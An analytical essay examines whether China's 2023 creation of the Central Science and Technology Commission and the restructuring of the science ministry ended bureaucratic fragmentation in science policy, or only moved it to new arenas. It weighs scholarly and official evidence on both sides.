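# China's 2023 science and technology reforms: did they end the system's fragmentation?

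## The fragmentation scholars described and the March 2023 reform plan

In March 2023 the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government created a Central Science and Technology Commission (the Commission), a Party body that ranks above the ministries. They also moved much of the work of the Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry) to other departments.

Since 1988 scholars have used the term "fragmented authoritarianism" to describe how China makes policy. In this view, ministries and localities below the top leadership share authority, bargain over policy and alter it as they carry it out. Observers disagree about whether the 2023 reform ended this in science and technology. Expert Briefings' *Reform will streamline science and technology in China* (2023) forecast less overlap and less fragmentation. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation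 (IGCC, 2025) went further, arguing that with the Commission in place, the leadership of Chinese science had almost returned to its Cold War form, a highly centralized apparatus under the Party. Yet in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, a working paper from the same institute, Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) expected the bureaucratic conflicts to persist and shift to different arenas.

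Scholars were asking whether China's policymaking was still fragmented before the 2023 reform. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) used the policy of fusing military and civilian industry to examine how far policymaking under Xi Jinping had already moved away from the theory of fragmented authoritarianism. Part of the disagreement is over what the theory originally claimed.

### Party, cabinet and ministries

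Two parallel hierarchies, the Party and the state, govern China. The Party's Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members, chooses a Politburo of about two dozen. The Politburo's small Standing Committee, led by General Secretary Xi, settles the largest questions. The premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which oversees 26 component departments, most of them ministries, and a larger number of lesser agencies. The Party sets policy and controls senior appointments, while the ministries draft rules, run programmes and spend money. Many people hold posts in both hierarchies. The premier, for example, also sits on the Standing Committee.

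Every province also has a Party committee and a government. A province has the same rank as a ministry, so a minister in Beijing cannot simply give orders to a provincial governor or to another minister. When a task involves more than one of these bodies, someone senior to everyone involved has to bring them together, usually through a leading group, which is a coordinating committee of senior officials. A Party commission is a more powerful version of a leading group.

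### What the theory claims

Brødsgaard, a scholar of the Chinese Party-state, traces the term to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, state the thesis that political authority in China is "fragmented and disjointed" everywhere beneath the top leaders.

The system divides work by function among bodies whose rank does not let them command one another, so a large project needs the consent of several of them. In the 1980s reformers let localities and bureaucratic units acquire funds outside the central budget, which allowed them to follow their own preferences and pay less attention to demands from above. Leaders also largely stopped purging or demoting officials whose proposals lost, so officials argued harder. When leaders asked for serious feasibility studies, units gathered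 information that favoured their own projects. The result was bargaining over resources among units that each hold an effective veto, so whoever wants a project has to strike deals with the others before it can begin.

Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, focused more on what happens after a decision. The agencies and regions that have to enforce central policy shape it to fit their own goals, and change is incremental. Mertha also found that marginal officials, journalists and non-governmental organizations had entered the policy process through gaps between agencies. In one dispute over a hydropower project, the debate shifted from developing western China to protecting a 2,000-year-old irrigation work, which gave the cultural relics bureau a legitimate reason to take part.

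The top leaders were still powerful in this account. Lieberthal and Lampton's contributors found that even in the late 1980s nobody seriously questioned the leaders' right to take any decision or redistribute power as they saw fit. They described the leading groups as a very concentrated form of central power, which ran on personal relationships and which the model could not usefully explain. Compliance lower down weakened mainly when the leaders looked hesitant or divided, or gave vague instructions.

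The theory also rested on narrow evidence. Most of it came from the economic bureaucracies, one of six clusters that Lieberthal distinguished, and systematic interviews included no one above the rank of vice-minister. When other scholars studied personnel, education and the army, they found much less bargaining. Lieberthal concluded that bargaining requires at least tangible resources at stake and policies loose enough to leave room for discretion in carrying them out.

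A new and stronger committee at the top is therefore poor evidence against the thesis, which allowed for such committees from the start. Evidence against it would have to come from lower levels of government, such as ministries no longer blocking one another or provinces carrying out central programmes as written. Science policy also seems to meet Lieberthal's conditions, since research grants are tangible and an instruction to master "key core technologies" leaves whoever receives it a lot of room to interpret it.

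### Science funding before 2023

*The Visible Hand* (2024), a Phenomenal World essay drawn from a book on the politics of Chinese science, recounts the history of science funding. From 1985 the State Council let one body, the State Science and Technology Commission, administer all operating expenses for civilian science. The science ministry succeeded the commission in 1998. In 2000 the government began to pay research money directly into the budgets of individual departments, while the science ministry kept the national programmes.

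Many central agencies distributed research money. When central departments first published their research spending, for 2011, the scholars Yutao Sun and Cong Cao had figures from 71 central agencies, Chemistry World reported. According to the University of Nottingham's *China's reform of R&D budget management doesn't go far enough*, they accepted that distributing money through many agencies might have advantages, but found that it came with poor coordination, opaque budgets and no overall design.

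The State Council was for a long time the highest authority in science policy, but coordination among the ministries beneath it was too weak to carry out its strategies, writes Qian (2023) in *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*. In 2020 the science ministry managed more than 40 billion yuan of research funding, the most of some 40 central departments that fund research, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023). Yet it had to negotiate with other departments to win support for its policies, and often struggled, said Li Zhimin, a former head of the education ministry's science and technology centre. Naughton and colleagues quote a Chinese commentary on scientists who exploited the weak coordination by changing a single project's name and emphasis and applying to several ministries for money.

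The government had identified the same problem years before. Early in 2014 the State Council (国务院, 2014) listed scattered and duplicated projects among the main faults of central research funding. In December, in a plan known as Document 64, it called the allocation of resources "fragmented" (碎片化), the same word the scholars used (国务院, 2014). The official commentary, *《关于深化中央财政科技计划（专项、基金等）管理改革的方案》政策解读*, attributed this to successive governments founding more and more programmes separately, with no overall design.

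Document 64 set out to merge the competitive programmes into five streams:

- the National Natural Science Foundation, for basic research;
- the national science and technology megaprojects, each aimed at a major product or industrial goal;
- a new National Key R&D Programme;
- funds to encourage innovation in companies, through venture capital and similar means;
- a programme for laboratories, research bases and talent.

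The third stream absorbed the most. It took in the science ministry's two best-known programmes, 863 for high technology and 973 for basic research, along with industrial research funds under the state planning commission and the industry ministry, and the research funds of various other departments. The reform covered more than half of the central government's civilian science money and nearly 40 managing departments, according to *863、973计划将终止 中国科研资助体系面临重大改革* (2015) in the journal 科技导报. The new streams were to replace the old programmes and funds completely in 2017.

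This was a serious reform, but it depended on agreement among ministries of equal rank. An interministerial joint meeting would review strategy, the layout of programmes and the choice of priorities. The science ministry would chair it but had no rank over the other members, which included the finance ministry and the planning commission. After the review, the finance ministry would allocate the budget. Specialist agencies would select and supervise projects, so that ministries no longer ran them directly. The merger did not include the steady funding of central institutes and universities. According to Phenomenal World, bodies such as the industry ministry, the agriculture ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences went on negotiating their own budgets, science included, with the finance ministry.

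Much of this evidence consists of complaints by officials and experts close to them, and people who want a reorganization have a motive to exaggerate the old system's faults. Sun and Cao's spending figures do not have that weakness, and neither do the procedures in Document 64, which make sense only if no ministry could coordinate the others by giving them orders.

### Three divisions under one word

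Writers on Chinese science use "fragmentation" for at least three different problems.

One kind of fragmentation is the division between ministries, where several central departments fund or regulate the same thing and none can overrule the rest. The duplicate applications are an example, as are most of the problems Document 64 tried to fix.

Another form of fragmentation is the division between the centre and the provinces. *A political give and take*, from the Beijing business school CKGSB, treats this separately as decentralization, meaning that subnational governments hold decision-making power and control resources. This differs from overlap among national agencies, though the provinces often reproduce that overlap. Chinese officials tend to treat the two together. For example, one aim of Document 64 was to break down the separation of "lines and blocks" (条块), where lines are the ministries'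 chains of command and blocks are the territories.

The last is the division between research and industry, which could persist even if the science bureaucracy were fully unified. Before the reforms of the late 1970s, central institutes did the research and enterprises concentrated on production, and the gap remained after the planned economy ended. *How to Rebuild China's 'Innovation System'* (Haluza, 2023) recounts that in March 2023 three science ministry officials and their co-authors were still complaining of too little interaction between education and industry, and of too few industry members in the innovation community.

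A reform can narrow one division while leaving another unchanged or widening it. If the government moves a research programme from the science ministry to the industry ministry, the programme is closer to the factories that might use its results, but one more central department has a research budget to defend. A commission that settles disputes between ministers does not by itself stop a province from subsidizing a favoured local company. A claim that the 2023 reform ended fragmentation, or failed to, is therefore unclear unless the analyst specifies which division is meant.

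### Two plans and their dates

Accounts of the March 2023 reforms often confuse two documents, the Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions and the State Council Institutional Reform Plan. The first covers Party bodies, the legislature, the State Council and the national advisory conference. The second derives from the first and covers only the government side.

The Party's Central Committee had adopted the wider plan at its second plenum before Xiao Jie (肖捷), secretary-general of the State Council, introduced the narrower State Council plan to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, on 7 March (*关于国务院机构改革方案的说明*, 2023). The legislature approved the narrower plan on 10 March, substantially as drafted (*国务院机构改革方案 (State Council Institutional Reform Plan) Approved by the National People's Congress*, 2023). The Party and the State Council published the full text of the wider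 plan on 16 March, according to the copy at 12371.cn (*中共中央 国务院印发《党和国家机构改革方案》*, 2023).

The legislature did not pass the wider plan, contrary to the headnote in the most used English version, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Xiao asked the delegates to consider changes to the component departments of the State Council, including the science ministry. The Commission is a Party body and did not need their vote. Xiao mentioned the Commission in his speech, but it does not appear in the bill's passage on the science ministry, which the People's Daily (人民日报) printed in *重新组建科学技术部* (2023). He attributed the change to the severity of international competition and of "external containment", which required better coordination of research on key technologies.

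### What the plan provides

The Commission's purpose, in the published text, is to strengthen the Party centre's "centralized and unified leadership" over science and technology. Its duties are to:

- coordinate the building of the national innovation system and the reform of science and technology institutions;
- study and deliberate on major national strategies, plans and policies;
- coordinate the solution of strategic problems that concern the whole field;
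- decide on national strategic tasks and major research projects;
- plan the layout of the national laboratories and other "strategic forces";
- coordinate the integration of military and civilian science and technology.

Most of the verbs in the list describe coordination or deliberation. The Chinese text uses a word for deciding (确定) only for tasks and major projects. The list doesn't mention budgets, but elsewhere, under the science ministry, the plan includes a general promise to reform how the government allocates and uses research funds.

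The plan abolished four leading groups to make room for the Commission. Naughton and colleagues describe three of them, all within the State Council system. The most senior was the National Science and Technology Leading Group, formed in 2018 under Premier Li Keqiang, with Vice-Premier Liu He as his deputy and an office in the science ministry. The second, a group for reform of the science system, dated from 2012, and Liu He chaired it from 2018. Under Document 64, major decisions about the research programmes went through this group before reaching the State Council. The third handled the medium- and long-term science plan that began in 2021, which the government has never released. Naughton and colleagues conclude from the end of these groups that the Party has taken over the overall design of science policy from the State Council. The fourth group oversaw the building of national laboratories,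 and little public information about it exists. Its title began with "Central", which usually marks a Party body, so the Party was already present in this field before 2023.

The reorganized science ministry as a whole serves as the Commission's office, while remaining a ministry under the State Council. By contrast, the same plan gave the new Central Financial Commission a separate office within the Party's own organization. The Party's new science body thus depends for its daily work on the ministry that had failed to coordinate its peers and that already housed the office of the main leading group. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether a new superior gives the ministry's officials more influence with other ministries. The ministry's assignments include improving the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), the official name for organizing state and market actors around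 technologies that the government has chosen.

The plan separately created a National Data Administration under the state planning commission to develop data resources and plan the digital economy.

The plan has a single line on provincial Party bodies for science, which says that provincial Party committees would form their own coordinating bodies "according to local conditions". The Chinese text calls the central Commission a decision-making, deliberative and coordinating body but omits "decision-making" (决策) for its provincial counterparts, a difference that is lost in CSET's translation. Other parts of the plan are more specific. For social work, where the Party also created a new central organ, the plan told Party committees in provinces, cities and counties to set up departments. For science, it fixed neither the form nor the powers of the provincial bodies, and it left the duties of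 local governments' science departments to local conditions as well. Provincial Party committees were to direct the local reforms and file their plans with the Party centre. The target for finishing the work was the end of 2023 for central institutions and the end of 2024 for local ones.

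## The case that the reform put the Party leadership in command

The first argument for real unification is that the Commission ranks higher than the bodies it replaced, which Naughton and colleagues attribute to three changes. The Commission can issue authoritative documents and regulations in its own name, whereas a leading group can bring ministries together but cannot issue such documents. It is a Party body, while its main predecessors belonged to the State Council. It also combines the mandates of three of the leading groups that the plan abolished. Naughton and colleagues expected every other organization, including the State Council, to conform to the Commission's decisions.

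If they are right, the reform fixed the main weakness of the earlier system. Under Document 64, the science ministry chaired a meeting of bodies of equal rank and had to persuade them. It can now approach the finance ministry as the office of a Party body that outranks both. Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025) describes the ministry as the Commission's executive arm and public face. The Commission sets priorities and writes plans, while the ministry deploys funds, builds national laboratories and supervises how regions carry out policy.

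The arrangement also gives the Commission a much larger staff than the offices of other Party commissions have. In his IGCC report *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Tai Ming Cheung (2025) puts the ministry at 364 established posts before the reform, and more than 1,000 people with its affiliated bodies.

### The nuclear weapons precedent

The Commission's high rank alone is weak evidence that the reform put the Party leadership in command, since the theory of fragmented authoritarianism always allowed for strong committees at the top. Naughton and colleagues therefore rely on history, arguing that China has set up a powerful directorate for technology three times before, each time after a foreign shock, and that the Commission is the fourth.

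The Party created the original Central Special Commission in 1962, after the split with the Soviet Union. Premier Zhou Enlai ran it and reported to Mao Zedong and the Politburo Standing Committee. Its members came from the Party, the government and the army, and it was meant to overcome bureaucratic fragmentation in the nuclear weapons and missile programmes. According to Naughton and colleagues, it coordinated 26 ministries and 900 separate entities. Between 1964 and 1970 China tested an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a ballistic missile, and launched a satellite.

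A successor followed in 1989, when Western countries cut off China's access to high technology and defence equipment after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. It answered to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Officially it only advised and coordinated, but under Premier Li Peng it made the key decisions on matters such as the space programme. The leadership founded another group, known as 995, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. That group, headed by the chairman of the Central Military Commission, still oversees advanced weapons.

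These cases show that Chinese leaders can make ministries work together when they care enough. They are weaker support for the argument from rank, because the 1989 body had low formal rank and still made the important decisions. Its influence depended on who sat on it and whether the top leaders were paying attention.

The comparison also favours the new Commission, because the earlier directorates had an easier task. They pursued a few military objectives, and the army is one of the fields where scholars found much less bargaining. Cheung notes that leaders could easily justify Mao's mobilizations because the country was on a war footing, but that even these had to contend with deeply fragmented bureaucracies. Weapons output also stayed low, whereas the new Commission has to get scores of technologies, many of them commercial, into production. Ministries may be less willing to give way on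 dozens of projects than on a single bomb programme.

### Ding Xuexiang and the Commission's work

In July 2023 Naughton and colleagues expected Xi to chair the Commission and argued that much of its future power would depend on his doing so. But state media revealed in June 2024 that its head was Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) still identified him as director in January of that year.

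Xi does not chair the Commission, so critics can fairly ask how it can command the system. Defenders can reasonably reply that Mao did not chair the 1962 commission either, and that Ding, who chairs this one, was Xi's chief of staff for ten years. Before that, Ding spent almost two decades in materials research and science administration in Shanghai, and Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, infers that Xi wanted someone who knew the field. Cheung argues that Xi still has the final say, since the Commission reports to him either directly or through the Standing Committee.

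Still, the choice of Ding, a vice-premier, weakens the argument from rank. The premier chaired the main leading group before 2023, and a vice-premier is the premier's subordinate in the State Council. Judged by its head alone, the Commission ranks no higher than that group did. Its advantage has to come from Ding's closeness to Xi, which outsiders cannot measure and which might not pass to a successor.

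The Commission first met on 10 July 2023, but state media did not report the meeting until 21 August, according to The Diplomat. By January 2024 the Commission had held three plenary meetings, about one a quarter, according to a report by Beijing's municipal science authorities. It has never published its membership, but the Ministry of Natural Resources has inadvertently revealed that its minister is a member. Because that ministry is not a leading science body, Cheung takes this as a sign that membership is broad.

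Goodrich pieced together some of its decisions from the disclosures of ministries, local governments and other agencies:

- In November 2023 it issued a plan that designated Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong Greater Bay Area as international innovation centres, and Chengdu-Chongqing, Wuhan and Xi'an as regional ones.
- It approved a new national megaproject for exploring and mining the deep earth, which was not on the original list of megaprojects.
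- It reviewed and approved the finance ministry's rules for central funds that support local science.
- Its office approved a laboratory in Xinjiang for very deep oil exploration, and joins the finance ministry in periodic reviews of the national R&D programme. Ministries send it reports on their projects twice a year.

This is the best evidence for the view, because it concerns what the Commission does rather than what its founders intended. It suggests that decisions have been recentralized, with those about megaprojects, laboratories and regional centres now going up to a Party body. The evidence on funding is thinner. The Commission approved a set of funding rules, but the finance ministry issued them, and large scientific facilities still appear to belong to the state planning commission.

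The Commission's secrecy limits what anyone can conclude about it. Goodrich found almost no public reference to its work on semiconductors or AI, the two fields where American restrictions hurt most, though he thought it was almost certainly active in both. A Reuters investigation from December 2025, carried by Daily Sabah, later described a secret project in Shenzhen to build a machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, with thousands of engineers. The project falls under a semiconductor strategy that, according to state media, Ding runs, which ties the Commission's head to the most important chip project in the country. But the investigation described the breakthrough as the culmination of a six-year initiative, so the effort began well before 2023.

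Defenders can fairly say that secrecy is normal for work of this kind, and that nobody doubts the authority of the 995 group, which is just as opaque. Silence is not evidence of weakness, but secrecy also skews what becomes public. An agency has good reason to announce that the Commission approved its project, while no ministry will announce that it stalled one of the Commission's decisions or bargained it down. The public record would therefore look fairly harmonious whether or not the ministries were still fighting.

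### How the new whole-nation system works

The Commission's main instrument is the new whole-nation system. The older term, "whole-nation system", described the mobilization behind China's nuclear bomb, and Chinese writers also use it for the way the state selects Olympic athletes. Officials began adding "new" around 2011, for the 16 megaprojects of the 2006–2020 science plan. The Party made the new system an official objective in October 2019, and in September 2022 Xi chaired the meeting that approved a resolution on improving it.

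The published excerpts of that resolution define the system as an organizational model and operating mechanism that serves major national needs and targets "key core technologies" and bottlenecks, meaning products that foreign governments could cut off. The market keeps the decisive role in allocating resources, while the government assigns responsibility for results and pools state research bodies with "social resources". Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* explains that the term covers private firms, local governments, policy banks and venture capital. According to the resolution, the system is new in its "better integration between a proactive government and an efficient market".

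That is vague, and the working details are mostly classified. From scattered Chinese sources, Naughton and colleagues reconstructed how an innovation consortium operates:

1. The government sets a target, most often a finished product and sometimes a technical achievement.
2. It organizes a group of participants under one lead organization, usually a state-owned enterprise or research institute, which answers for reaching the target.
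3. The members are of several kinds, such as institutes, national laboratories, universities, state firms, private firms and high-technology zones.
4. The government changes what each member gains from the work. A research institute, for instance, earns rewards for meeting technical targets and transferring its results, and publications count for less.
5. The lead organization uses contracts and competition where it can, and subcontracts tasks to small specialist firms.

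One favoured form of competition is the open call (揭榜挂帅), in which the government publishes a technical problem and any company, institute or individual may propose a solution. Some calls also ask which technologies the government should target. Naughton and colleagues find it almost comic that local governments have asked citizens to help find bottlenecks that deserve emergency treatment. Such requests also show a limit of command, since leaders depend on the people below them to identify the problems.

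The procedure addresses two kinds of fragmentation. Making a single lead organization responsible for a product should reduce duplication among ministries, and putting laboratories and manufacturers in one group should narrow the gap between research and industry. Chinese analysts contrast this with the planned economy, when the state usually gave a project to a single research unit within one industry. According to Cheung, the organizers of the Chang'e-4 mission to the far side of the moon accepted research bids from institutions outside the aerospace sector.

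Naughton and colleagues describe in detail one consortium, which develops a microwave and millimetre-wave device made from gallium nitride. This semiconductor suits high power, frequencies and temperatures, and so has uses in 5G base stations and military equipment. The industry ministry and the agency that oversees central state-owned enterprises put the device on a list of 16 products for 2022. The selection favoured applicants that could develop and make the product without foreign suppliers. The China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned conglomerate, dominates the consortium, and its innovation centre for this class of semiconductors is the lead institute. The 21 participants are four national technology innovation centres, four research institutes, 11 enterprises and two universities. All four research institutes belong to the conglomerate, and only two of the enterprises are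 private.

The case shows that the state can name a product and put one organization in charge of it. It is less useful as evidence about the 2023 reform, because the list was for the year before the Commission existed and a third central body, the science ministry, had approved the lead institute. It is also not hard for a lead group to get cooperation from institutes it already owns. A consortium in which rival ministries or private competitors had to give something up would be a tougher test. Naughton and colleagues report no results from this consortium.

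Official accounts also have trouble showing results from the reform. Jamestown lists achievements that Beijing credits to the system, including the Chang'e moon missions, the Beidou navigation satellites and the C919 airliner. These programmes all began long before the Commission was created, so they show that China could already organize large projects under the arrangements that the reformers called fragmented.

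Chinese specialists want to keep the system narrow. Qin Wenbo of the Shanghai Academy of Sciences warned against applying it too broadly. Li Zhe, of the science ministry's think tank, said that it does not suit technology aimed at market competition or curiosity-driven basic research, and that even some key core technologies fall outside it. Yang Hongshan of Renmin University cited AI applications as an example of a field where companies were already very active and the state should protect their drive. Wang Zhigang, the science minister at the time, said that government was not the main actor in innovation or in solving core technical problems.

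The evidence supports the claim that the leadership can take command in fields it has singled out, but the people closest to the system do not describe it as commanding all of Chinese science. Even in those fields, it has to choose among projects. Naughton and colleagues estimated in 2023 that there were as many as fifty national projects, and they asked how planners would rank so many that all have high priority.

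### A return to mobilization

Cheung goes furthest, arguing that Chinese science leadership has almost returned to its Cold War form, though he grants that the Commission has a far larger, more commercial and more international system to run. He also notes that four of the 24 Politburo members chosen in 2022 had backgrounds in the space and defence industries or military procurement, by his count the highest share ever.

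By 2025 the state had set up two dozen central consortia in fields such as industrial software, advanced materials and carbon capture. Most are elite consortia, for which central agencies choose the members and assign a state-owned enterprise to lead. Below them, provinces, cities and companies formed thousands of looser consortia for commercial reasons.

Two details in Cheung's account make the command look less unified. The central consortia come under the state-assets agency, a government body whose authority over these enterprises long predates the Commission. Three bodies also share the leadership of strategic technology: the 995 group for defence, a separate Party commission for military-civil fusion, and the Commission for mainly civilian work. The older bodies remain even though the reform plan assigned the Commission to coordinate civilian and military science.

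This side of the debate also relies on a small, connected group of researchers. Cheung co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Goodrich is a fellow of the institute that Cheung directs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be, although Goodrich's list of decisions can be judged separately because it comes from Chinese agencies' disclosures.

Adam Bartley, a researcher at RMIT University in Australia, reaches a more moderate conclusion in *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025), an essay in the Journal of East Asia Security. He starts from "securitization", which means treating a subject as a matter of national security and so justifying tighter control. China's 2017 AI plan urged local governments to "forcefully develop new AI industries" and put little weight on coordination. Local governments took the plan as permission to compete with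 one another within Beijing's limits. This worked until American export bans cut off the supply of foreign chips, which local subsidies could not replace. China had aimed to meet 70% of its own semiconductor needs by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at 30%.

Bartley argues that central planners have taken over more of the coordination since 2022. When the Party classifies a technology as strategically vital, it asserts vertical control and makes ministries, companies and institutes follow its direction. For other technologies, decentralized competition continues. He concludes that this challenges the theory of fragmented authoritarianism but does not show that China is a single rational actor, and that a hybrid model fits best.

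He draws partly on a theory of "flexible authoritarianism". As the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* summarizes it, state-backed actors may innovate and seek profit as long as they stay close to interests the state defines. The theory is based on evidence from foreign policy, and nobody has shown that it applies to research funding.

The hybrid model is plausible and agrees with what Li and Qin say about the proper scope of the whole-nation system, but Bartley's evidence for a turning point in 2022 is weak. He cites two documents in which Beijing promised coordination, one of them a 2021 plan for data centres. Both are instructions, so they show what Beijing wanted but not whether anyone complied. He also cites Xi's complaint in July 2025 about reckless and duplicated local investment in strategic industries. Bartley treats the speech as a further clampdown,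 but it equally suggests that local governments were still behaving as before, three years into the supposed shift. He never discusses the Commission, so his essay supports the idea of a trend towards central control but does not show that the 2023 reform caused it.

### Official claims of unity

Chinese officials go further than any of these scholars. In May 2025 state television said that the new Commission and the reorganized ministry had systematically restructured and wholly reshaped the leadership of science. Science minister Yin Hejun said in a lecture on 25 June 2026, which the People's Daily published in July, that a pattern of "one chessboard" (一盘棋), the image of a single player moving all the pieces, had "basically taken shape" in national science work.

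This is an official claim, and Yin runs the ministry that serves as the Commission's office, so he was assessing his own work. He described it as an achievement of the whole period since 2012 and did not credit the 2023 reform in particular. The figures he went on to give, such as a rise in national research spending from 1.03 trillion yuan in 2012 to 3.93 trillion in 2025, measure the size of Chinese science and would look the same even if the agencies spending the money had not consulted one another.

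Two days after the lecture appeared in print, Xi was less satisfied in a speech to the country's leading scientists, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed. He listed the poor effectiveness of science spending among the remaining problems and said institutions and mechanisms still had blockages. The next day Ding, the head of the Commission, told the same gathering to use the new whole-nation system to strengthen the coordination of forces, the pooling of resources and "central-local joint action" (央地联动), according to Xinhua's Chinese report. Three years after the reform, he was still asking the centre and the provinces to work together. Xinhua's English version, *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026), leaves out the phrase "central-local joint action".

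## The case that the reform moved bureaucratic divisions instead of ending them

Although Naughton and colleagues see authority in the Commission, they expect the ministries below it to go on fighting in different arenas. Their reason is that the reformers moved functions from the science ministry to at least six other departments, and each transfer created a new boundary where two organizations can claim the same work. They made this prediction in July 2023, before most of the transfers had taken place. The science ministry and the National Data Administration are good places to test it, because the reform shrank the ministry and created the data agency.

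### What the science ministry gave up

According to the official text in the People's Daily, the science ministry handed over:

- planning for rural science, to the agriculture ministry;
- planning for science that serves social development, to the state planning commission, the environment ministry, the National Health Commission and others;
- planning for high-technology industry, guidance of the high-technology zones and other science parks, and guidance of technology markets and brokers, to the industry ministry;
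- recruitment of foreign experts, to the human resources ministry.

Caixin notes that the science ministry had absorbed the foreign experts agency only in 2018, so this part of the reform undid the government's own merger.

One reasonable argument for these moves is that the agriculture and industry ministries are closer to the farms and factories that use research. Naughton and colleagues also cite the scientist Xie Xiaoliang, who said that joint management of drug and vaccine research by the science ministry and the health commission had slowed the response to COVID-19. Putting one body in charge of that work should remove a bureaucratic boundary. But Naughton and colleagues doubt that such transfers generally remove boundaries, and they expect unclear divisions of responsibility to persist or even get worse.

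The high-technology zones were probably the most important loss. In 2020 there were 169 of them, and they produced 13.3% of China's GDP, according to the ministry's own data. Companies in the zones accounted for 49% of all company research spending and 49% of the country's international patent applications.

These figures overstate the ministry's loss because they measure the companies in the zones, not anything the ministry owned or spent. The ministry guided the zones through its Torch centre. Naughton and colleagues argue that the ministry lost subordinates eager to please it, the discretion that came from having them, and a way to see for itself what companies were doing.

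The zones are also the clearest case of a division that moved. The science ministry is still responsible for the whole "innovation chain", from research to finished product. Under the official text, it remains in charge of the national technology transfer system and regional innovation systems. But the industry ministry now guides the zones, the technology markets and the brokers, through which a lot of technology transfer happens. Two ministries now have responsibilities in a field that one used to manage alone.

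There are some signs of friction over the handover. Naughton and colleagues reported in 2023 that, by some accounts, the ministries were still contesting control of the zones. The Party and the State Council did not publish detailed plans for the industry, environment and health bodies until October, seven months after the reform, which Trivium China's *MoSTly done* (2023) took as a sign of "internal horse trading". That is a guess based on timing, and the delay may have had little to do with science, since the deadline was the end of the year and the same batch included the central bank's plan.

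The industry ministry has since built up its own capacity. According to China Policy's *industry ministry sets up high-tech department for future industries*, the ministry's new High-Tech Department has six divisions, including two for critical technologies and one for coordinating major projects. The science ministry is still responsible for the national science megaprojects, so the two ministries could come into conflict here too.

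### Where the project money went

The reformers also took away the four agencies through which the ministry ran research projects. These agencies draft the guidelines for proposals, evaluate the applications and monitor the work. Naughton and colleagues give their science budgets for 2022:

| Agency | Budget (billion yuan) | New parent body |
|---|---|---|
| High-Tech R&D Center | 13.29 | National Natural Science Foundation |
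| 21st Century Agenda Center | 5.56 | National Natural Science Foundation |
| Biotech Center | 2.87 | National Health Commission |
| Rural Technology Center | 2.24 | Agriculture ministry |

The High-Tech R&D Center is the most important because it manages most of the key projects in the National Key R&D Programme. The 21st Century Agenda Center handles research on the environment, climate, oceans and disasters.

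The science ministry formally lost agencies with combined budgets of almost 24 billion yuan. But the two largest, with 79% of that money, went to the National Natural Science Foundation, which the ministry still administers, according to the official text. Only about 5 billion yuan went to bodies outside the ministry's control.

The ministry's loss is partly real, however. The foundation is a large organization with its own budget (42.68 billion yuan in 2022), and Naughton and colleagues estimate that the transfer increases the money it oversees by about 40%. A ministry official who wants to favour a project now has to go through the foundation. The biologist Rao Yi proposed something similar in *Nature* in 2004, when he and two co-authors complained that the ministry's administrators had power over scientists but lacked the expertise to use it. Rao welcomed the 2023 reform as correct but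 19 years late.

For the smaller agencies, the reform may have replaced one meddling ministry with another. Naughton and colleagues expect agriculture and health officials to know their fields better than the science ministry did, but also to have stronger incentives to interfere. Li Zhimin, the former education ministry official, sees an advantage in splitting project approval among several agencies, because it puts an outside check on individuals. That may be right, but it also brings back the kind of dispersal that Document 64 tried to reduce.

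### The promise of 2018

The government had already promised in Document 64 to take the science ministry out of project management. The 2018 reorganization repeated the aim, using the slogan of separating the athletes from the referees. It gave eight agencies expanded authority to manage projects but left four of them under the ministry's direct control, and the 2023 reform moved those four.

Naughton and colleagues call the 2023 transfer a tacit admission that the 2018 reorganization had not worked. They infer that ministry officials could not resist steering money to their pet projects and preferred researchers. Whatever the cause, the government had to announce the same separation a third time, which is a good reason not to treat the text of the 2023 plan as evidence of what happened afterwards.

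The 2023 version does have a better chance of lasting. In 2018 the ministry was supposed to keep its distance from agencies that it still controlled, whereas this time the agencies left. The weak point is the foundation, which reports to the same ministry whose officials found it hard to stay out of project decisions. Their temptation to interfere is weaker than before, but it remains.

### More power with fewer projects

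Other analysts think the ministry gained from these changes because its previous role had created a conflict of interest. Li told Caixin that the ministry had been making the plans and distributing the money while also acting as "referee, athlete, and judge." Other departments had little reason to accept coordination from a rival for the same funds. Liu Yidong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences expected the ministry to evaluate research more objectively once it stopped running projects.

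MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) extends the argument from rank, claiming that other departments will read anything the ministry issues as the will of the Politburo Standing Committee. It cites new guidelines that the Commission, acting through the ministry, got the industry ministry, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to adopt. These guidelines emphasize the Commission's oversight of national key R&D projects. The transport ministry was drafting similar rules to keep its projects eligible for central money.

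The industry ministry's acceptance of the new rules is the best evidence that the science ministry gained power, because the industry ministry also gained the most from the transfers. But a ministry can adopt guidelines without changing what it funds. A case in which the Commission's office overrode a ministry's funding choice would settle the matter, and MacroPolo does not report one. MacroPolo ends unsure whether the many organizations involved will play their parts.

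Ethics policy is a second example of the ministry relying on the Commission's authority. In September 2023 the ministry issued rules on the ethical review of research with nine other bodies, including the science commission of the armed forces. According to the start of the notice, the Commission had agreed to the rules. The ministry can evidently lead a large group when it has the Commission's support. But ten bodies still signed the rules, which did not involve a budget. Ethics review is an easier subject than research money, over which Lieberthal would expect the hardest bargaining.

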